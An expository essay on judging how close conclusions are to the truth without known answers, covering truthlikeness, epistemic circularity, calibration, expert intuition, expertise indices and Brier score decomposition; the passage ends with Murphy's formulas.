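# How to judge whether a conclusion is close to the truth when the right answer is not known

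## What "close to the truth" means and what can be checked without knowing the answer

People and AI systems often reach conclusions that nobody can compare with a correct answer. A doctor diagnoses a disease for which no perfect test exists, a forecaster puts a probability on an event in 2060, and a physicist measures a constant whose value no one knows beforehand. Anyone judging the accuracy of these conclusions lacks the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer, known independently of the judgement being tested. Statisticians, psychologists, philosophers and metrologists (specialists in measurement) have all worked on how to judge accuracy without it.

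A shop owner hires five people from a rival shop, and all five quit within a year. She concludes that people from that shop do not stay. This is an *inductive conclusion*, a general claim or prediction drawn from observed cases, and it can be false even if every observation behind it is true. Five people is a small sample, and they may all have quit because of the same bad supervisor. The next day she interviews an applicant, feels within a minute that he would be rude to customers, and turns him away. This is an *intuitive conclusion*, a judgement someone makes without being able to state the reasoning behind it. Because she didn't hire him, no later event will settle whether she was right. Her *confidence*, meaning how sure she is, whether or not she states it as a probability, may be equally high in both cases, and it might be no higher if she had kept careful records on two hundred hires.

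### Closeness for numbers, probabilities and theories

For a quantity, closeness to the truth is the size of the error. *Truthlikeness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) uses the number of planets in the solar system as an example. The true number is eight, so an answer of nine is off by one and an answer of nine billion is off by almost nine billion. Which answer is closer can depend on how the error is measured. If the true number is 8, guesses of 4 and 16 are off by four and eight, but they are equally close when measured by proportion because each is off by a factor of two. An answer can also be true without being close to the truth. "Between seven and nine planets" and "zero planets or more" are both true, but the second is nearly worthless.

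A stated probability needs a different measure, because rain on one afternoon does not make "a 70 per cent chance of rain" true or false. The usual method is to code the outcome as 1 or 0 and score the distance between that number and the probability. The best-known such score, the Brier score, squares the distance. If every possible answer carries the same weight, these scores ignore how far a wrong answer is from the right one. A person certain of nine planets and a person certain of nine billion score the same, because both are certain of a wrong answer. The philosopher James M. Joyce defended this feature in 1998. He argued that Kepler's belief in elliptical orbits was more accurate than Copernicus's belief in circular ones only because it brought with it many other true beliefs, such as that the earth's average distance from the sun differs between seasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia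 of Philosophy rejects this defence, citing later work by Graham Oddie, because adding up accuracy over all the answers does not reliably rank false theories by how close they are to the truth.

Closeness to the truth is especially hard to define for theories. Physicists regard Newton's theory of gravity as strictly false but also as a very good approximation, and it is surprisingly hard to say what "a very good approximation" means here. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the first serious attempt in the early 1960s, under the name *verisimilitude*, by comparing everything that follows logically from each theory. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequence that B lacks, and A also either has a true consequence that B lacks or avoids a false one that B has. If the subscripts T and F denote a theory's sets of true and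 false consequences, the definition requires that B<sub>T</sub> ⊆ A<sub>T</sub> and A<sub>F</sub> ⊆ B<sub>F</sub>, with at least one inclusion strict.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. For example, suppose today's weather is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A it is cold, rainy and windy, and according to theory B it is cold, dry and windy. A contains one mistake and B contains two, so A should count as closer to the truth.

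On Popper's definition, neither A nor B is closer to the truth. A has a true consequence that B lacks, "it is rainy". But A also implies the falsehood "it is cold", so it implies "it is rainy and cold", which is false and does not follow from B. A avoids B's false consequence "it is dry", but it also lacks one of B's true consequences. Because B implies "it is dry", it implies "if it is cold, it is dry", and standard logic counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false, as it is here. A cannot imply this conditional, because A implies "it is cold" and would then also imply "it is dry", which it does not.

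Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the general proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Joining any true sentence that A alone implies to any falsehood that A implies produces a falsehood that A alone implies, so the problem isn't limited to the weather example. Popper was tempted to count only true consequences instead, but then, absurdly, adding anything to a false theory improves it. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Other philosophers tried to save the original definition by counting only a theory's relevant consequences. Niiniluoto, a philosopher who has studied truthlikeness since 1975, recalls immediately objecting to one such proposal when he encountered it in 1986.

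In the approach that replaced Popper's, proposed by Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, a theory's truthlikeness depends on how closely the situation it describes resembles the actual one. In the weather case, the simplest measure counts wrong features, giving one for "cold, rainy and windy", two for "cold, dry and windy" and three for "cold, dry and still". If a theory leaves something open, it covers several possible situations, and one option is to average the errors over them. "Hot and rainy" covers a windy day (no errors) and a still day (one error), so it gets 0.5. The false theory "hot, rainy and still" gets 1. "Either hot or not" covers all eight possible days and gets 1.5, so this measure can place a false theory closer to the truth than a true but uninformative one, as it should.

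Averaging can give odd results too. "Hot or dry" and "hot, dry or windy" are both true, and the first is more informative, yet it comes out slightly further from the truth (1.5 against 1.4). Philosophers have proposed several rival formulas without agreeing on one. Miller raised a deeper objection, that the count depends on the vocabulary. Call a day "minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. The true weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. "Cold, rainy and windy" becomes cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan, with three errors, while "cold, dry and still" becomes cold, minnesotan and arizonan, with only one. This reverses their original ranking, although the weather is the same. Defenders of the similarity approach reply either that heat and rain are real features of the world and "minnesotan" is a contrivance, or that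 the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. The first reply is plausible for weather but much weaker for an unfinished science, where scientists are often still trying to find out which features are real.

### Knowing what closeness is and being able to tell

Popper never claimed that people could use his definition to tell how close a theory is to the truth. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes him as wanting to be able to say that Einstein's theory, though probably not true, approximates the truth better than Newton's, but not supposing that there could be a criterion for applying this notion, any more than there is one for truth. Critics responded that people who can find out the truth don't need the notion of closeness to it, and people who can't find out the truth can't find out how close they are either.

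The second half of the dilemma is too strong, because partial knowledge can be enough to tell which of two theories is closer to the truth. Someone who knows only that it is raining can tell that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the temperature and wind, because the two theories differ only about the rain. This assumes that the theories are compared in the ordinary vocabulary.

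Learning something true and reasoning correctly from it can move a person further from the right answer. Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 planets or 100, and then learns that there are more than 7. She concludes that there are 100, which is further from the actual number, 8, than 7 is.

Niiniluoto's proposal for the general case is to estimate closeness in the way one estimates any other unknown magnitude. List the possible truths, work out how close the theory would be under each, multiply by the probability of each on the evidence, and add up:

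expected closeness of A = Σ (closeness of A if C<sub>i</sub> is the truth) × (probability of C<sub>i</sub> given the evidence)

If it is certainly raining, and heat and wind each have a 50% chance, the description "cold, rainy and windy" has one expected error and "cold, dry and windy" has two. Philosophers have made no significant progress in working out such estimates for real scientific theories, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025). The calculation also needs probabilities, which usually come from whoever reached the conclusion in doubt.

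### Using a judge to check the same judge

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared using reasoning to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave the problem its modern form. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I want to know whether your eyesight can be trusted. I could look for myself, but then I am trusting eyesight. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Even if I collected a thousand such checks and found that 97 per cent of the beliefs were true, I would still be assuming that eyesight is reliable, which is what I set out to show.

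Alston called this kind of argument *epistemically circular*. A person can claim to be justified in accepting its premises only by treating the source as reliable. The argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all "basic" sources, meaning that any otherwise good argument for the reliability of one of them relies on that same source.

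Alston judged the argument less harshly than this suggests. If a person can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch simply because she sees one, without first proving that sight is reliable, then the premises of the thousand-check argument can be justified, and so can its conclusion. Demanding the proof first would start a regress, since any proof she offered would need its own proof. Alston conceded that the argument will not persuade anyone who really doubts eyesight. In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he also conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could defend crystal balls by the same steps, so the argument does not help distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that do not.

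In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel stipulated that the gauge does work, and used the case against theories of knowledge on which Roxanne would come to know this through her procedure. But her record doesn't help us judge the gauge's accuracy. Her procedure could not detect an error, so a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record.

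Unlike someone who doubts all perception, Roxanne can check her gauge by putting a measured amount of fuel into an empty tank. Most judgements that matter in practice are more like the gauge than like eyesight as a whole. For each, the useful question is whether the answer can be found, even in a few cases, without relying on the judge. Where it can't, the circularity is a serious problem, and critics of philosophical intuitions have built an argument on it.

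### Four properties that are easy to confuse with accuracy

If a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg heavy, a 70 kg man who steps on it five times will read 73 kg each time. The scale has perfect *repeatability*, which means that the same judge gives the same answer when asked the same question again, but every reading is wrong. (Papers on language models call repeatability self-consistency.) Metrologists distinguish repeatability from correctness, and JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations* has separate entries for accuracy, precision, systematic error and random error.

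Psychologists use repeatability as a test when they have no better one. In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues call it a "silver standard", below the "gold standards" of coherence and of correspondence with ground truth. They describe a 1998 Swedish experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure from 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The researchers could not find out what had happened to the patients, but they could compare each doctor's two answers to the same case. The answers were within 10 percentage points of each other 62 per cent of the time and more than 20 points apart 13 per cent of the time. Two estimates more than 20 points apart cannot both be within 10 points of the right one, so a failure of repeatability shows that at least one answer is wrong. Repeatable answers are much weaker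 evidence of accuracy, because a scale stuck at 73 also gives the same reading every time. Psychologists therefore also test for discrimination, which means giving different answers to different cases.

*Coherence* means that answers to related questions fit together by the rules of logic and probability. Tests of coherence are called consistency checks. The man, whose own weight showed as 73 kg, weighs his suitcase, which is really 10 kg, and the scale shows 13. He then steps on the scale holding the suitcase, and it shows 83. Since 73 and 13 make 86, he can tell the scale is faulty without knowing either true weight. The check catches this fault because the scale adds the same 3 kg however much is on it. If the scale had instead read 5 per cent too high, it would have shown 73.5, 10.5 and 84, and the check would have missed the fault because these wrong readings add up.

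*Agreement* means that different judges or methods give the same answer. If the man borrows a second scale and it also reads 73, whether that should reassure him depends on where the second scale came from. Two scales from a factory that set every spring wrongly will agree because of a *shared error*, a mistake that has the same cause in several sources. He wants *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is fixed, knowing one source's error doesn't help predict another's. Scales of different design from unconnected makers may come close to this, though he can't confirm it from the matching readings alone.

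*Calibration* is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often she is right. Of the claims to which a calibrated judge gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out true. Suppose the man says, each time a guest steps on his scale, that he is 90 per cent sure the reading is within a kilogram of the guest's real weight. If he were calibrated, about nine in ten of those statements would be right. None of them is, and he could learn this only by weighing some guests on a scale he has good reason to trust. Checking calibration therefore requires some ground truth, unlike checking repeatability, coherence or agreement.

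### The indirect evidence

When the answer to a question isn't available, evidence about a judge has to come from their other judgments. For the shop owner who rejected an applicant, one source is how the people she did hire turned out. An examiner could also give her *seed questions*, whose answers the examiner knows or will soon know, mixed in with the questions that nobody can check. For example, she might read the interview notes of twenty people who went on to work in other shops and say which of them had been rude to customers, without seeing their employers' later assessments.

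The examiner can test the interviewer's answers for coherence, for example by checking that she never rates an applicant as more likely to stay two years than one. The examiner can also check whether her answers agree with those of a second interviewer who has not spoken to her.

The conditions in which a person learned to judge are also evidence of how reliable her judgment is. Mellers and colleagues note that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn from it. They give weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as examples of people who are well calibrated in their own fields. A shop owner gets some feedback on the people she hires but none on those she turns away.

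## Expert intuition and the feeling of being sure

The shop owner who lost all five recruits became certain on very little evidence. Trained statisticians make the same mistake. People who study a question for a long time can also become more certain without becoming more accurate.

### Certainty after little evidence and after a lot

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various realistic experiments. Researchers often choose this number by feel. Kahneman and Klein recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experts who followed their intuitions chose badly and drew wrong conclusions, although they certainly knew the rules that applied. When Tversky and Kahneman published the study in 1971, they urged researchers to compute sample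 sizes rather than rely on intuition.

The arithmetic is simple when every case has turned out the same way. Suppose a treatment has worked for three patients out of three. If its true success rate is *p* and the patients' results are independent, the chance of such a run is *p*³. Setting *p*³ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.37. A treatment that fails nearly two patients in three would therefore still produce three successes out of three about one time in twenty. Statisticians call 37 per cent the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate. For *n* successes in *n* trials, the general formula is:

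lower bound = 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

Five out of five gives a lower limit of 55 per cent, so the shop owner's experience is compatible with almost half of the people from the rival shop staying longer than a year. Sixty out of sixty gives a lower limit of 95 per cent. A doctor may feel equally sure of a treatment after it has worked for all of three patients or all of sixty, but a treatment that usually fails could plausibly produce only the first record.

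The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of the ones the conclusion is about. If the shop owner had hired sixty people from the rival shop and her bad supervisor had driven out all sixty, the formula would still give 95 per cent, even though she would have learned very little about the rival's staff. Hiring sixty more people under the same supervisor would make the figure look more precise without correcting it.

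People can also be overconfident when they work carefully. The psychologist Paul Slovic tested eight experienced handicappers, who predict the order in which racehorses will finish, and described the experiment in an unpublished 1973 manuscript. *Partial review / thoughts / summaries of "Psychology of Intelligence Analysis"* quotes Richards Heuer's account of it from a 1999 CIA book for intelligence analysts. From 88 variables on a typical chart of horses' past performance, each handicapper picked the five he would most want to know, then the ten, the twenty and the forty. Slovic gave them real data for 40 past races, after removing anything that could identify the horses, and they ranked the top five horses in each race. They did this four times for every race, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, and each time stated their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent.

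Average accuracy was the same at all four levels of information. As they received more data, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three did not change. All eight became steadily more confident. Eight people is a small sample, and each man started with the variables he valued most, so the later ones probably had less to add. Still, three of the eight became more confident while their predictions got worse, so their confidence cannot have reflected their accuracy.

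### Where the feeling comes from

Kahneman and Klein offer an explanation that fits both cases. How sure people feel often depends much more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore make people very sure. Many facts about a racehorse overlap. For example, a horse that wins often will also have high earnings, but a handicapper who reads both facts may feel that he has found two reasons to back it.

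Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, turned a similar idea into a model. He started from a puzzling result. In 1975 he had shown people pairs of opposites from foreign languages, such as *tuun* and *luk*, and asked which word meant "deep" and which "shallow". They were right 58 per cent of the time, somewhat better than chance. When they called their answer a wild guess, they were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent when they were most confident. Some of them had never heard of the languages, so it was hard to see how they could tell their good guesses from their bad ones.

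In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat proposed that when people choose between two possible answers, they pick the one favoured by most of the considerations that come to mind, and feel more confident the more one-sided those considerations are. For example, someone asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia might think that Sydney is bigger, that it is more famous, and that someone once said the capital was a planned city. In this model, each consideration favours one answer, and all of them count equally. Some may be images or associations that the person could not put into words. The few that come to mind are drawn from a larger pool, which people with similar experience largely share, and chance partly decides which ones appear on a given occasion.

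The simplest measure of one-sidedness is the share of considerations that favour the chosen answer, though Koriat's own calculations use a closely related measure of spread. He calls one-sidedness "self-consistency", meaning agreement among the considerations in one person's mind on one occasion, which is different from repeatability.

Suppose 70 per cent of the considerations in the shared pool favour Sydney, and each person draws seven. Koriat chose a number around seven because people asked to list their reasons gave about three on average, and he assumed they had others they could not put into words. By the binomial distribution, each person has an 87 per cent chance of drawing at least four considerations that favour Sydney, so about 87 per cent of people would answer Sydney.

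The people who answer "Sydney" will also feel surer than those who answer "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital. A third of all samples contain six or seven considerations for Sydney, while only 4 in 1,000 contain six or seven for Canberra. On average, 74 per cent of the considerations in a person's sample will support their answer if they choose Sydney, against 61 per cent if they choose Canberra. If confidence works this way, it is an estimate of whether the person would give the same answer again, and it matches accuracy only when the shared pool favours the right answer.

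Koriat tested this in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), four years before he published the full model. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each answer, they stated the probability that it was right, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent. After a short break, they answered all the questions again. Koriat deliberately included many misleading questions because the popular answer to an ordinary question is usually also the correct one, which would have made it impossible to tell whether confidence rose with an answer's popularity or its correctness.

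He counted an answer as popular if at least 28 of the 41 students chose it, which is more than chance would readily produce. The popular answer was right on 35 questions and wrong on 13, and neither answer was popular enough to count on the other 57. He then used a correlation called gamma to measure how well each student's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gamma is based on every pair of one right and one wrong answer by the same student, except pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of these pairs in which the student was surer of the right answer, minus the share in which the student was surer of the wrong one.

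| Questions | Number | Average gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Popular answer right | 35 | +0.47 |
| No clearly popular answer | 57 | +0.04 |
| Popular answer wrong | 13 | −0.24 |

A gamma of +0.47 means that students were surer of the right answer in about 74 per cent of such pairs. A gamma of −0.24 means they were surer of it in 38 per cent, so anyone using the students' confidence to pick out their correct answers would have done better by tossing a coin. On the 13 questions where the popular answer was wrong, the students were right 23 per cent of the time but were 69 per cent confident on average. Koriat split the group into a better-informed and a worse-informed half and found the same pattern in both.

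Speed and repeatability failed in the same way as checks on an answer. Students chose popular answers faster and repeated them more often in the second round (86 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for unpopular answers). Where the popular answer was wrong, they gave wrong answers faster than right ones and were more likely to repeat them. Repeatability is therefore a poor check when the pool of considerations behind an answer is misleading. The same problem arises when engineers ask a language model the same question many times.

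Confidence can still be informative in ordinary life, where popular answers are right more often than not. Koriat deliberately looked for misleading questions, so their proportion in his test doesn't show how common they are elsewhere. Another possible explanation for why confidence follows popularity is that people infer answers from learned cues, such as guessing a city's size from whether it has a famous football team. On either explanation, a person can't tell from the feeling of being sure alone whether a question is misleading. Other people can't tell from her manner either. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance as "modest".

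### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

If someone's confidence depends on what they have learned from experience, it makes sense to examine that experience. Kahneman and Klein did this, having started with opposing views of expert intuition.

Gary Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews. The commanders usually thought of only one option before acting, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't make it work. Other researchers in his tradition studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but when the researchers went through particular cases with them, the researchers uncovered a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared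 in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

Kahneman had a less encouraging formative experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training, and felt strongly that he knew each of them and could foresee how they would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. The feeling remained just as strong, and he named it the "illusion of validity".

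Kahneman and Klein agreed with Herbert Simon that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. They therefore gave two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain something to recognise, and the expert must have learned to recognise it.

The first is a regular environment, in which stable relationships connect identifiable cues to what happens next. The expert need not be able to name the cues. A burning building very likely gives signs before it collapses, and an infant gives signs before it becomes visibly ill. Share prices are different, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed the price up. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class as picking shares. A regular environment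 can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands but makes money over time by knowing which bets are favourable.

The second condition is prolonged practice with feedback that is prompt and clear. A nurse soon finds out whether the infant was infected. A psychotherapist may get quick feedback on how a patient responds in a session, but feedback on long-term predictions is late, sparse and ambiguous.

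Prompt feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers, did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. His record was excellent, and each success must have made him surer. An examiner therefore also has to check whether the judge's own actions help produce the outcomes that seem to confirm the judgement. The shop owner has a similar problem if she is cold to new staff she has a bad feeling about.

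Both conditions apply to tasks, and one profession may include very different tasks. Auditors can be skilled at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. The analyst's real knowledge of the company makes the second judgement feel as solid as the first.

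Kahneman and Klein called their paper "a failure to disagree", but they still had different hunches about how often professional intuition goes wrong. Klein thought that experts who face direct consequences for their errors, such as engineers, tend to know where their competence ends, while Kahneman was more struck by professionals who do not know this. They also differed about using simple mechanical rules in place of expert judgement. In a review of 136 studies, such rules were more accurate than clinicians in 63 studies and less accurate in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Both men accepted this evidence, but when organisations resisted such rules or had trouble using them, Kahneman tended to see an obstacle to overcome and Klein a reason to doubt the value of the rules.

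Their two research traditions also define an expert differently, and the difference matters more when the right answer is unknown. Klein's colleagues usually rely on the profession's own judgment. If firefighters say that a fire would have spread less had a certain captain been there, they count that captain as an expert. Kahneman's colleagues prefer to compare the professional with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. A clinician who does better than novices but worse than a formula can pass the first test and fail the second. The first test also relies on agreement within the profession, so if the whole profession shares an error, its members will nominate the people who make that error most readily.

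### How to tell whether an environment is regular

An examiner can check the second condition without knowing the answer. She can ask how many infants a nurse has cared for and how soon the test results came back. Regularity is much harder to check, as Kahneman and Klein admit. Their example is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of experts' political and economic forecasts. Nobody could be sure at the start what he would find, and it took him fifteen years to show that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who simply read newspapers.

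Sometimes an argument about causes can take the place of evidence about outcomes. The argument about share prices is one example, although it assumes that traders quickly act on useful public information. For politics, Kahneman and Klein suggest imagining the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their example is persuasive about forecasts over many decades, since no one could have predicted history from facts of that kind. It helps much less in judging whether an experienced diplomat can foresee the fall of a government next year.

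Kahneman and Klein also treat experts' repeated failure as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible, but experts can fail in a regular environment if their feedback is poor. Later tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community asked about events with deadlines, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. According to research that Mellers and colleagues cite, the most accurate participants, known as superforecasters, beat US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30 per cent. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's claim about long-term forecasts, but it shows that failure over one period is weak evidence about regularity over a shorter one. Researchers learned this only by waiting for the outcomes and scoring the forecasts.

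Agreement among experts is even weaker evidence. If experienced judges give very different answers to the same case, most of them have not found a regularity, whether or not one exists. If they agree, they may have found one, or they may agree because they had the same teachers. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn which players would succeed, yet they were often swayed by players' looks and overlooked statistics that mattered. Their case also suggests that people can meet both conditions fairly well and still fail to develop the skill.

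An examiner who has enough outcomes from similar cases to show that an environment is regular can usually make better use of those cases as seed questions to test the judge directly. Kahneman and Klein's rule is therefore most useful as a reason for withholding trust. If a judge has never received feedback, or if there is a good argument that no cues exist, her confidence should count for very little. When the rule supports trusting a judge, someone has normally had to compare judgements of that kind with the right answers. The nurses' signs deserved trust largely because blood tests could later confirm them.

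### Scoring a judge without the answers

Some judges apply what they have learned more consistently than others, and an examiner can measure this consistency without knowing the right answers. Lewis Goldberg showed in a 1970 experiment that consistency also affects accuracy. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg had independent diagnoses for all 861 patients. For each clinician, he derived a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained only the clinician's own weighting, so the clinicians must have been losing accuracy by applying it inconsistently.

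Weiss and Shanteau, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), combined steadiness with discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. They argued that an expert needs both, and they put the two requirements into one ratio, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index:

index = discrimination between cases ÷ inconsistency on the same case

With numerical ratings, both parts are variances. Suppose three interviewers each read the files of three job applicants and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each applicant is to stay for two years. Weeks later, once they have forgotten their first ratings, they rate the same files again.

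| Interviewer | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20, 30 | 50, 60 | 80, 90 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Ben | 40, 60 | 65, 45 | 50, 70 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Carl | 20, 22 | 50, 52 | 80, 82 | 1,800 | 2 | 900 |

Ana's average ratings for the three files are 25, 55 and 85, and her overall average is 55. The squared distances from 55 are 900, 0 and 900, which add up to 1,800. Her discrimination is this total multiplied by two, because she rated each file twice, and divided by two, the number of files minus one, which gives 1,800 again. Her inconsistency depends on how far each rating is from the average for its file, which is always 5 points. The squared distances add up to 50 per file and 150 in all, and dividing by the number of files gives 50. Her index is 1,800 ÷ 50 = 36. Ben hardly distinguishes between the applicants and often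 contradicts himself, so his index is below 1.

Carl has by far the highest score. Suppose he has been rating the applicants by height, which he reads off each file, and height has nothing to do with how long people stay. He separates the applicants clearly and gives nearly the same ratings every time, so he meets both requirements almost perfectly while knowing nothing about how long anyone will stay. Weiss and Shanteau recognised from the start that someone can score highly without being a good judge, although a good judge will score highly.

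*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) reports two tests of the index on tasks with known answers. In one, 20 students did hard sums and multiplications in their heads under time pressure, working through each set of problems twice. In the other, 12 experienced golfers putted twice from each of several starting points towards a mark on artificial turf. The researchers ranked the participants by the index and by the average size of their errors, and the two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. They calculated the golfers' index only from how far the ball rolled, without using the distance to the target, so 0.68 is impressive. But a golfer who always hit the ball a third too far would still have scored well on the index.

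In the same experiments, ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer worked better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. Weiss and colleagues say this works when the group does the task reasonably well. Students' errors in arithmetic tend to fall on both sides of the right answer and cancel out. On Koriat's 13 questions with a popular wrong answer, the same method would have ranked highest the students who were most often wrong.

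Results from aviation are mixed. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in various weather scenarios. In the first study, the three groups did not differ significantly on the index, and the index was unrelated to flying experience. A second study with a changed procedure found a link. Experience is only a rough substitute for skill, so neither result establishes whether the index measures accuracy in this task.

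An examiner who suspects Carl can catch him by preparing pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's height. If his ratings differ within a pair, height is influencing them. But she has to think of height first and know that it is irrelevant. Weiss and colleagues similarly say that choosing what to measure takes knowledge of the field. In studies of simulated air traffic control, researchers eventually settled on the time an aircraft takes to pass through a sector. Designing the test therefore requires some ground truth, even though calculating the index does not.

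Mellers and colleagues gave tests of this kind to people whose accuracy they already knew. They ran two surveys, six months apart, comparing superforecasters, who had been in the top 2 per cent of the tournaments, with ordinary forecasters and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The first survey had 173 superforecasters and the second had 67. They measured discrimination and consistency separately instead of calculating the Weiss–Shanteau ratio.

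Participants read statements about current events, such as one calling it "likely" that China would take over a shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014. The statements combined five phrases, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", with five events. For each statement, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the writer had in mind, and the lowest and highest plausible values. Superforecasters discriminated more between the phrases, leaving a wider gap between the two extremes. The results on consistency depended on the measure. Superforecasters were no better than the others at giving a phrase such as "likely" much the same number whatever the event, but they gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, for example, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, against 39 for undergraduates. Narrow ranges don't quite show repeatability, though,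 because nobody answered the same item twice, and an overconfident person would give narrow ranges too.

The researchers also tested coherence with probability problems. In one, participants had to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. They were told that 1 per cent of women her age have the disease, and that a mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who do not. The answer is about 8 per cent, because out of 10,000 such women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it would test positive. Forty per cent of superforecasters got this right, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary forecasters and 11 per cent of undergraduates. The superforecasters who got it wrong were about as far off as the other participants who got it wrong.

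When Mellers and colleagues combined all these measures into one score, it correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, and higher still after they corrected for measurement error. The separate skills were only loosely related, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.39. The combined figures probably overstate how well the tests identify superforecasters, because the comparison groups had different experience and, in the undergraduates' case, also differed in age and education. The researchers had also chosen the superforecasters for their record of correct forecasts, so the surveys show that accurate people tend to do well on such tests. An examiner with no track record to go on needs to know the reverse, which is how many of the people who do well are accurate.

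## Forecasts that are scored when the outcome arrives

When a forecasting question has a deadline, the outcome eventually becomes known, so an examiner with enough forecasts can measure a forecaster's accuracy directly. It is harder to say what a good score shows about her knowledge, especially if she goes on to answer questions that will not be resolved for decades.

### The Brier score and its three parts

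Over *N* forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) explains that the score is *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by stating what she believes. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100 per cent instead, she can expect 0.30.

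Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Dora forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. Emil forecasts 90 per cent on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 10 per cent on the other 50, of which 5 are wet. Fay copies Emil but rounds his forecasts to 100 per cent and 0 per cent.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
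| Emil | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fay | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The three middle columns come from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Group the days by forecast, so that on n<sub>k</sub> days the forecaster said p<sub>k</sub> and it rained on a share f<sub>k</sub> of them, and let f be the share of wet days overall. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

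reliability = (1/N) Σ n<sub>k</sub> (p<sub>k</sub> − f<sub>k</sub>)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ n<sub>k</sub> (f<sub>k</sub> − f)²

uncertainty = f (1 − f)

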